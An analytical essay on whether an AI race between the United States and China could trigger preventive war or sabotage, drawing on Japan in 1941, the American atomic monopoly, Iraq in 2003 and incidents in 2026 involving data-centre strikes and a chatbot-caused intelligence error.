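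The suspicion was wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. But Iraq had found it very hard to prove that it had no such weapons. Saddam also had a reason to leave some doubt, because he did not want to look defenceless to Iran, but this helped the case for invading.

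The theory explains well how a powerful state could attack on weak evidence, but it is less convincing as a full account of the decision to invade Iraq. United Nations inspectors were back in the country by November 2002 and were asking for more time when the invasion began. If uncertainty had been the main problem, a few more months of inspections should have appealed to Washington. Debs and Monteiro would answer that inspections could never have found everything. David Lake, who also studies bargaining and war, gives more weight to mistakes that the theory leaves out. He argues that leaders on both sides deceived themselves and did not learn from the information they had.

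As with Iraq, outsiders cannot easily tell whether an AI programme is dangerous, and a government that fears the worst may treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so American leaders did not have to consider whether an invasion would lead to a nuclear strike on New York.

### How well AI programmes fit the theory

Companies announce their spending on AI, and satellites can photograph their data centres. But outsiders cannot see whether a government is using those data centres for a military project, or how well the project is going. The theory therefore fits only if the hidden investment is the military use of AI.

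Satellite images do little to expose a secret programme to disable nuclear forces with AI. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has one. A state with such a programme would certainly build large data centres, and a state without one would build them 90 percent of the time for commercial reasons. Seeing the data centres therefore raises the analyst's estimate only to about 22 percent. Investigators in Iraq hoped to find evidence that an innocent country would not have, but the most visible evidence in AI looks almost the same whether or not a country has a secret programme.

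AI development is also harder to deter than a bomb programme, which costs money, because AI companies hope to make a profit. If the investment in the example earned 3 instead of costing 2 when no war followed, the rival would have to detect about 82 percent of projects to discourage them, up from 72 percent. A government that wanted to reassure its rival by slowing down would also have to restrain some of its richest companies.

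The greatest difference from Iraq is how much a state would lose by going to war. Suppose it would lose 100 instead of 5 by fighting another nuclear power. No state would accept that loss to avoid losing 20, so the threat of war would not deter either side, and both would go ahead with their projects. This fits the present race, in which neither Washington nor Beijing has slowed its AI industry for fear of an attack.

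Sabotage lowers the expected loss again, to 2 for an operation with a 2 percent chance of causing that war. Such an operation would be worth attempting on a 10 percent suspicion if it were certain to work, and on a 50 percent suspicion if it worked one time in five. Under this theory, mistaken invasions between nuclear powers should therefore be few, but some mistaken sabotage is quite possible.

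Debs and Monteiro also assume that the investing state knows what it is building. AI developers often do not know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. An American president could sincerely tell Beijing that no breakthrough was near and be wrong a month later. Chinese officials would then have reason to discount the next assurance, even if they believed the president had been honest.

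### What each side believes

Two governments that misjudge the race can both think they are ahead, or both think they are behind. Whether this frightens them depends on what they expect to happen to a lead. It may grow if AI speeds up AI research, or shrink if rivals can copy the leader's work. The table assumes that both governments expect the same thing.

| | China thinks it is ahead | China thinks it is behind |
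|---|---|---|
| **The United States thinks it is ahead** | If leads grow, both feel secure. If leads shrink, both expect to decline. | If leads grow, only China expects to decline. If leads shrink, only the United States does. |
| **The United States thinks it is behind** | If leads grow, only the United States expects to decline. If leads shrink, only China does. | If leads grow, both expect to decline. If leads shrink, both feel secure. |

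The most dangerous situation is therefore one in which both governments think they are behind in a race where leads grow, or both think they are ahead in a race where leads shrink. Either way, both have a reason to act soon. Each would also misread the other, because a government that thinks it is losing expects its rival to feel confident. If Chinese officials believed the United States was winning, they would see an American cyberattack as an attempt to defeat them for good, even though the officials in Washington who ordered it might have thought they were losing. Neither government would promise restraint, since each would think it was the one that needed such a promise.

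When both sides feel secure, neither has a preventive motive for war, but they could still fight over something else. If each thought its AI gave it the stronger armed forces, both might refuse to back down in a crisis over Taiwan. One of them would be wrong, and might not find out until fighting had begun.

Ordinary mistakes about who is ahead do not raise the average number of governments that expect to decline. Suppose the United States is ahead, leads grow, and each government judges its own position correctly 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that both are right and only China expects to decline, and a 4 percent chance that both are wrong and only the United States does. There is a 16 percent chance that both expect to decline and a 16 percent chance that neither does. The average is exactly one government, the same as if both always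 knew the truth.

Mistakes are more worrying if each side tends to overestimate the other. Intelligence agencies have reason to assume the worst about a rival's secret projects, because missing a real threat is usually more embarrassing than reporting a false one. Suppose the United States wrongly thinks it is behind 40 percent of the time, while China wrongly thinks it is ahead only 10 percent of the time. If these errors are independent, there is a 36 percent chance that both expect to decline and a 6 percent chance that both feel secure.

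### Does doubt cause attacks or prevent them?

Political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the opening chapter of the collection on the AGI race, argues that the long period of ambiguity before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe. A state that cannot tell whether a new capability is defensive assumes the worst, builds up its own forces, and may decide to strike before its position worsens. Kreps compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty led to repeated crises.

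She concludes that a faster race could be safer, provided that governments can see enough of each other's progress. She thinks AGI, once it exists, could also help them avoid war by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Governments and companies could build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them, without needing an international body to own them.

Brundage disagrees about speed. He thinks competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety, and the editors of the collection ask whether the same pressure would make openness less likely. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long and dangerous wait, while Brundage expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short, but there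 will also be little time to agree on common tests.

Kreps's historical comparison only partly supports her argument. The Cuban missile crisis became a confrontation only after the United States obtained clear evidence of the Soviet missiles. Clear evidence that a rival's AI project is about to succeed could also lead to a confrontation.

Doubt can also make leaders hesitate, because attacking a harmless project would risk nuclear war for nothing. The table uses the earlier odds for sabotage and missile strikes to show how high the chance of being overtaken must be before each government would rather attack than wait.

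| Government | Sabotage | Missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard that fears for its survival | 10% | 26% |
| Laggard with moderate fears | 19% | 48% |
| Leader about to lose its lead | 46% | Never |

With these numbers, doubt restrains the leader far more than the laggard. The leader would approve sabotage only if it thought its chance of being overtaken was close to even, and it would not launch missiles even if it were certain. The frightened laggard would approve sabotage if it thought the chance was one in ten. Uncertainty about who is ahead could easily leave a government with that much suspicion.

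Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, offers weak evidence that governments would act on where they think they stand, whether or not they are right. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The evidence is weak partly because the players know that nobody will die.

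Kreps is probably right that ambiguity encourages worst-case thinking, but its effect on action depends on how bad a mistake would be. Doubt is a good reason not to bomb a nuclear power but a much weaker reason not to break into its networks, and a government that hopes to learn more about a rival's project may begin with a break-in. Even if the intruders were only gathering information, the rival could not be sure that they had not also prepared to shut the project down.

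More openness would help most if both governments thought they were behind, since at least one would learn that it was not. If both thought they were ahead in a race where leads grow, openness would frighten the one that learned it was behind. Recent disclosures by American companies show the problem. Kaplan published his data to help developers agree on how to slow down, but within a day Jiqizhixin told Chinese readers that American laboratories had models well ahead of anything they had released.

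The tools Kreps recommends have also become less informative. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, which would let states check on each other without intrusive inspections. Cottier and Bye's work shows that outsiders can already do much of this. But if algorithms account for most of the progress, a state could keep to an agreed number of chips and still pull ahead.

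Inspectors inside the laboratories would learn more, though a company has good reason to limit what they share. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping other developers move faster, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A government trying to reassure a rival would face the same difficulty, because the details most likely to convince the rival could also help it catch up.

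## What past power shifts between rivals show

The numbers in the examples so far are invented, because nobody has measured how much a government would fear losing an AI race, but past rivalries provide a partial check. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, when it was the weaker country and expected the gap to widen. After 1945 the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union and expected to lose much of its advantage, but it decided not to attack.

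### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets. American officials applied the order so strictly that oil sales stopped, and the British and Dutch cut off supplies too. Japanese leaders thought they had enough oil for about two years, or eighteen months if they went to war.

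The Japanese navy also faced a deadline, because the US Congress had approved an enormous shipbuilding programme in 1940. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of American strength in late 1941 to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Japan was a much weaker country than the United States, but for a short time it had the stronger forces in the western Pacific.

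Japan's leaders spent months considering alternatives to war with the United States. The prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, tried to arrange a meeting with Roosevelt, but the army refused to leave China, and Washington wanted agreement on the main issues first. Attacking only the British and Dutch colonies would have secured oil, but the navy expected the United States to join that war anyway, and the American-held Philippines lay beside the shipping route to Japan. At a conference on 1 November, under a new prime minister, Tojo Hideki, ministers and commanders chose to prepare for war while negotiating for another month, rather than avoid war and endure the shortages or decide on war at once.

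At that conference the finance minister, Kaya Okinori, asked whether the American fleet would attack if Japan held back. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, could not say, but he still thought it would be easier to fight now than in three years. This is an unusually pure example of Levy's preventive motive, since Nagano admitted that the later war might never come.

Japan's leaders planned to seize the oil and rubber of South-East Asia, defend a ring of Pacific islands, and hold out until the Americans tired of fighting, preferably after Germany had beaten Britain. They did not plan to conquer the United States. Some Japanese experts expected the plan to fail. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told Prime Minister Konoe in 1940 that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. A government institute ran a war game in the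 summer of 1941 and predicted defeat.

In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), the political scientist Randall Schweller cites Scott Sagan's argument that Japan's decision to attack the United States was rational, contrary to the long-held conventional view. A state can sensibly go to war if it expects to do better than it would at peace. Suppose Japan's leaders valued keeping their empire at 100, life under American terms at 20, and total defeat at 0. Any chance of success above 20 percent would then have justified war. If they had valued life under American terms at 60, they would have needed a chance above 60 percent, and few of them were that confident about a long war.

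The gamble therefore made sense only to people who saw the American terms as almost as bad as defeat. Those terms would have required Japan to give up its conquests in China but not its independence, and Japan later grew rich without an empire. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, classifies the attack as motivated by security, because the embargo had made Japanese leaders desperate, but adds that Japan had created the problem by invading China. Many historians now combine these views. They say Japan's leaders knew the odds were poor but still preferred a gamble to giving up China, and that rivalry between the army and navy made it hard for anyone in the government to argue openly for backing down.

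American officials did not see how desperate Tokyo was. On 27 November Stanley Hornbeck, a senior State Department adviser on East Asia, offered odds of five to one against war by 15 December. Washington had used economic pressure partly because it looked safer than force. A leader in AI might restrict chip exports for the same reason and would risk the same reaction, because pressure that gradually weakens a rival gives it a reason to act before it gets weaker.

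### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Some Americans wanted to preserve this monopoly by force. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.

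The US government expected its nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

The United States had several options besides preventive war. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, on terms that the Soviet Union rejected. The United States also helped rebuild Western Europe and joined NATO. After the Soviet test, NSC-68, a government policy paper, compared four courses: continuing as before, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and quickly building up American forces. It estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to seriously damage the United States, and recommended the build-up.

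The argument became public in the summer of 1950, while American troops were fighting in Korea. The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States might start a war to compel peace. Days later the head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson. President Truman told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

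One explanation for this restraint is that the monopoly gave the United States only a limited military advantage. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity but would not by itself force a surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun much of Western Europe.

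Weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because American leaders kept rejecting preventive war as their arsenal grew. In 1954 a study group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the government consider provoking a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this would betray American principles. President Eisenhower had raised the idea himself a year earlier, but he also asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left no government between the Elbe and Vladivostok. By the end of 1954 he had approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

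Many people at the time thought public opinion would not allow a preventive war. Schweller cites Brodie, who considered preventive war an unrealistic policy for the United States, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who called it "abhorrent to democratic public opinion". Morgenthau thought Western publics could accept a war that came as a catastrophe or as another nation's crime, but not one their own government had planned.

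Historians disagree about how much weight to give each reason. Marc Trachtenberg found that preventive thinking was far more common inside the government than public statements suggested, so moral revulsion alone probably does not explain the outcome. Most accounts also cite the military obstacles. Those obstacles mattered more in the 1940s, when the United States had few bombs, and the likely destruction mattered more in the 1950s, when both sides had them.

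The American numerical lead in warheads grew in these years. The United States had roughly 200 bombs at the time of the first Soviet test and more than 2,000 by 1955, when the Soviet Union had perhaps 200. But Americans were becoming less safe, because a much smaller Soviet force could eventually destroy their cities. Similarly, a leader in AI could keep pulling ahead in the quality of its models and still feel that it was declining if its rival's weaker models could do serious harm.

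States without the bomb also took some of the larger risks. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, more than a year before its first nuclear test. Truman could have sent an armed convoy, but he supplied the city by air. In late 1950 China attacked American forces in Korea, though it had no nuclear weapons and the United States had several hundred. Lebow writes that China first tried to deter an American invasion of North Korea and then intervened to protect Manchuria and the Communist revolution.

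In both crises the side that was behind in nuclear weapons was more willing to take a chance, which fits the argument that laggards accept more risk. But neither Stalin nor Mao was trying to stop an American breakthrough, and both had large armies near the disputed places. The superpowers showed restraint again in the 1960s, when American and then Soviet officials considered attacking China's young nuclear programme but did not.

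### What the statistics can test

Two cases are too few to show how often expected decline leads to war. Statistical studies are difficult because researchers can measure the power a state had, but not the power its rivals expected it to have. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a model to predict states' future power and used its predictions as a proxy for leaders' expectations. They found that when one state's expected chance of winning a future war against another rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

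This supports the theory, but a model's prediction may differ from what leaders believed, as the CIA's error in 1949 suggests. War is also so rare that even a large relative increase can leave it very unlikely. For example, if two states had a one-in-a-thousand chance of war each year, doubling it would raise it to two in a thousand.

Lebow reaches a much less favourable conclusion by studying motives. He lists 94 wars between 1648 and 2008 that caused at least 1,000 combat deaths and involved at least one rising, great or dominant power. He uses historical studies, and sometimes original documents, to decide who started each war and why. A few wars have more than one motive, so he counts 107 motives in total.

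| Motive for starting the war | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (rank among states) | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

Lebow counts preventive wars under security, which accounts for less than a fifth of the motives even though he defines it broadly to be fair to his opponents. He also finds that dominant powers never started a war against a rising power. In his view, the evidence supports neither power transition theory nor rationalist theories such as Fearon's and Powell's.

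That is too strong a conclusion to draw from a list of wars. The list leaves out every power shift that ended peacefully, so it cannot show whether expecting to decline makes war more likely. Bell and Johnson's comparison can in principle. Assigning motives to wars also requires judgement. Lebow counts the First World War under both standing and security, although he thinks standing was the main cause.

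His finding about dominant powers is based on only three states: Spain for ten years, France until 1815 and the United States since 1917. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 were "great powers" in this scheme, as were their main rivals other than the United States. The finding therefore provides no evidence about the two wars that theorists of decline discuss most often.

Standing may nevertheless matter in an AI race, because a government could want to be first for the sake of its rank even if it saw no threat to its security. According to Lebow, leaders who care about honour take equally large risks to gain something and to avoid losing it. If he is right, a rising state that is competing for standing may not show the caution that prospect theory predicts.

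Lebow's evidence on how leaders judge risk is more troubling. He counts nine wars that drew in most of the great powers, and every great or dominant power that started one eventually lost. In six, the attackers expected a short war against an isolated enemy and did not foresee who else would join. Case studies suggest this is partly because leaders who think only war can remove a threat tend to play down the dangers of war, look for encouraging intelligence and ignore warnings.

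The side that is ahead could also underestimate the risk of nuclear war if it trusts a new weapon too much. But according to Lebow, governments are most tempted to underestimate that risk when they see no other way out, which sounds more like the side that is behind.

Attacks on nuclear programmes more closely resemble attacks on AI projects. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered it. Both were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the state with the programme was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Washington sees China as meeting all three conditions. Unlike China, however, the targets in the study did not have nuclear weapons.

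All the statistical work has the same gap. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, counts about one war between great powers per decade over five centuries and arguably none since 1945. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other in only a handful of clashes, such as the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. In none of these did one side start fighting to stop the other from becoming more powerful. The long peace suggests that nuclear weapons make rivals careful, but it doesn't show what a rival would do if it expected its weapons to stop working.

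### Do democracies hold back?

Schweller found that no democracy had ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger, while authoritarian leaders in decline had usually preferred to fight. Declining democracies made concessions, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on the challenger's type of government. By this pattern, a declining China would be more dangerous than a declining United States, whichever of them led in AI.

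Later events seem at first to contradict the finding. RAND describes the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preventive, as does Kocher in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. Kocher says the same of any American war to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and in 2026 it and Israel went to war with Iran. To the extent that the aim was to prevent an Iranian bomb, that war was preventive too. Israel, also a democracy, carried out the Osirak raid, though one air raid falls far short of the 1,000 battle deaths that Schweller requires for a war.

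Schweller argues that democratic opinion and institutions discourage preventive war against strong opponents but not against weak ones. The cases of Iraq and Iran are consistent with this argument, because neither country could have overtaken the United States. The narrower claim, that democracies do not start preventive wars against rivals close to their own strength, has therefore held since 1992.

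The restraint democracies have shown towards strong, rising rivals is a less reliable guide to an AI race than it looks. Few democracies have faced such a rival, so the record is short, and attacking a strong state is likely to go badly for any government. American restraint towards the Soviet Union may have been due as much to the Soviet army as to American voters.

Voters also cannot object to an operation they do not know about. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, both democracies, and there was no public debate beforehand. If democracy restrains a country that is ahead in AI, it probably restrains missile strikes much more than sabotage.

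### Two incidents in 2026

In March 2026, Iran hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a war. An Iranian news agency linked the Bahrain attack to the site's supposed role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, but it is not known whether the strikes affected its work.

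Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres are weak evidence of whether China would bomb one in Virginia. Iran was already at war, and it was not trying to prevent a breakthrough in AI. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that the strikes began the day after the United States and Israel opened the war. Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards described a later strike on the Bahrain site as retaliation for assassinations. The data centres were also in two countries without nuclear weapons.

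After Iran's strikes, Amazon announced in September that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Data centres are easy to disable because they depend on exposed cooling equipment. But Amazon told its customers to move to other regions, so the strikes did not stop the company from operating. In the earlier example, a leader whose attack bought only six months would accept less than a 1 percent risk of nuclear war.

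The other incident involved two nuclear powers. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that during the same war, an intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how this happened. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the answer into the standard report format, which made it look like ordinary intelligence. Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying material and stopped the operation.

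In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that the mistake could have led to human extinction. That goes far beyond what the sources described. One anonymous source said that the report "almost started a war", but boarding a merchant ship would have been only a first step, and China might well have limited itself to a protest.

The incident also did not involve a shift in power, so it cannot show which side of an AI race would accept more risk. It does show how a government could take a risk against a nuclear rival because of a threat that did not exist. An AI-written report that a Chinese laboratory was weeks from AGI would be much harder to check than a ship's hold, and officials who believed it might feel they had no time to review the underlying intelligence.

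### How far the cases resemble an AI race

| | Where it resembles an AI race | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Japan in 1941** | A weaker state expected to fall further behind, and the leader's trade restrictions gave it a deadline. | Neither side had nuclear weapons, and Japan could calculate when its oil would run out. |
| **The United States, 1945–55** | A leader expected to lose a technological monopoly and misjudged when. | The monopoly lasted four years, and everyone knew what the weapon could do. |

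The largest difference between China's position and Japan's is nuclear weapons. American forces needed more than three years to defeat Japan, and Japanese leaders could hope that the Americans would give up before then. Chinese leaders who attacked the United States could lose their cities within hours. They also have a nuclear deterrent, so they have less reason than Japan's leaders did to think that falling behind would leave them helpless. Both facts should make China more cautious than Japan was, unless its leaders come to believe that American AI will make the deterrent useless.

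Losing access to chips is also less urgent than losing access to oil. Japan burned its oil reserves every day, but the chips in a Chinese data centre keep working after new supplies stop, and China makes some of its own. A chip embargo therefore slows a programme without forcing it to end by a particular date. A Chinese government that disliked its prospects could start with something much smaller than Pearl Harbor, such as a cyberattack. That option makes an immediate war less likely, but it makes the first step towards one easier to take.

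The American case is more reassuring about leaders, at least on the surface. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with until 1949, yet the United States did not attack. A president considering a strike on China today would face about 620 warheads. The lead at stake is also shorter than the four-year atomic monopoly. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), some people inside the Trump administration fear losing an advantage that they put at roughly six months. Having better AI models for that long should not justify a war if the atomic monopoly did not.

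But the United States showed restraint after 1945 partly because the bomb could not win a war against the Soviet Union. A country leading the AI race might think it no longer faced the problem the Harmon committee described if it trusted an AI-designed weapon to disable its rival's forces. American leaders also expected the Soviet Union to become roughly their equal, and found that they could live with that. They did not expect that whichever side first reached some further stage of nuclear technology would stay ahead permanently, as some people now expect of superintelligence.

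American leaders also had almost ten years to debate preventive war. In that time, officers studied what an attack would achieve, one president publicly dismissed the idea, and his successor considered it and then decided against it. Japan's leaders made their choice in about four months, as their oil ran down. A government that expected a rival to reach AGI within the year would have a timetable much closer to Japan's.
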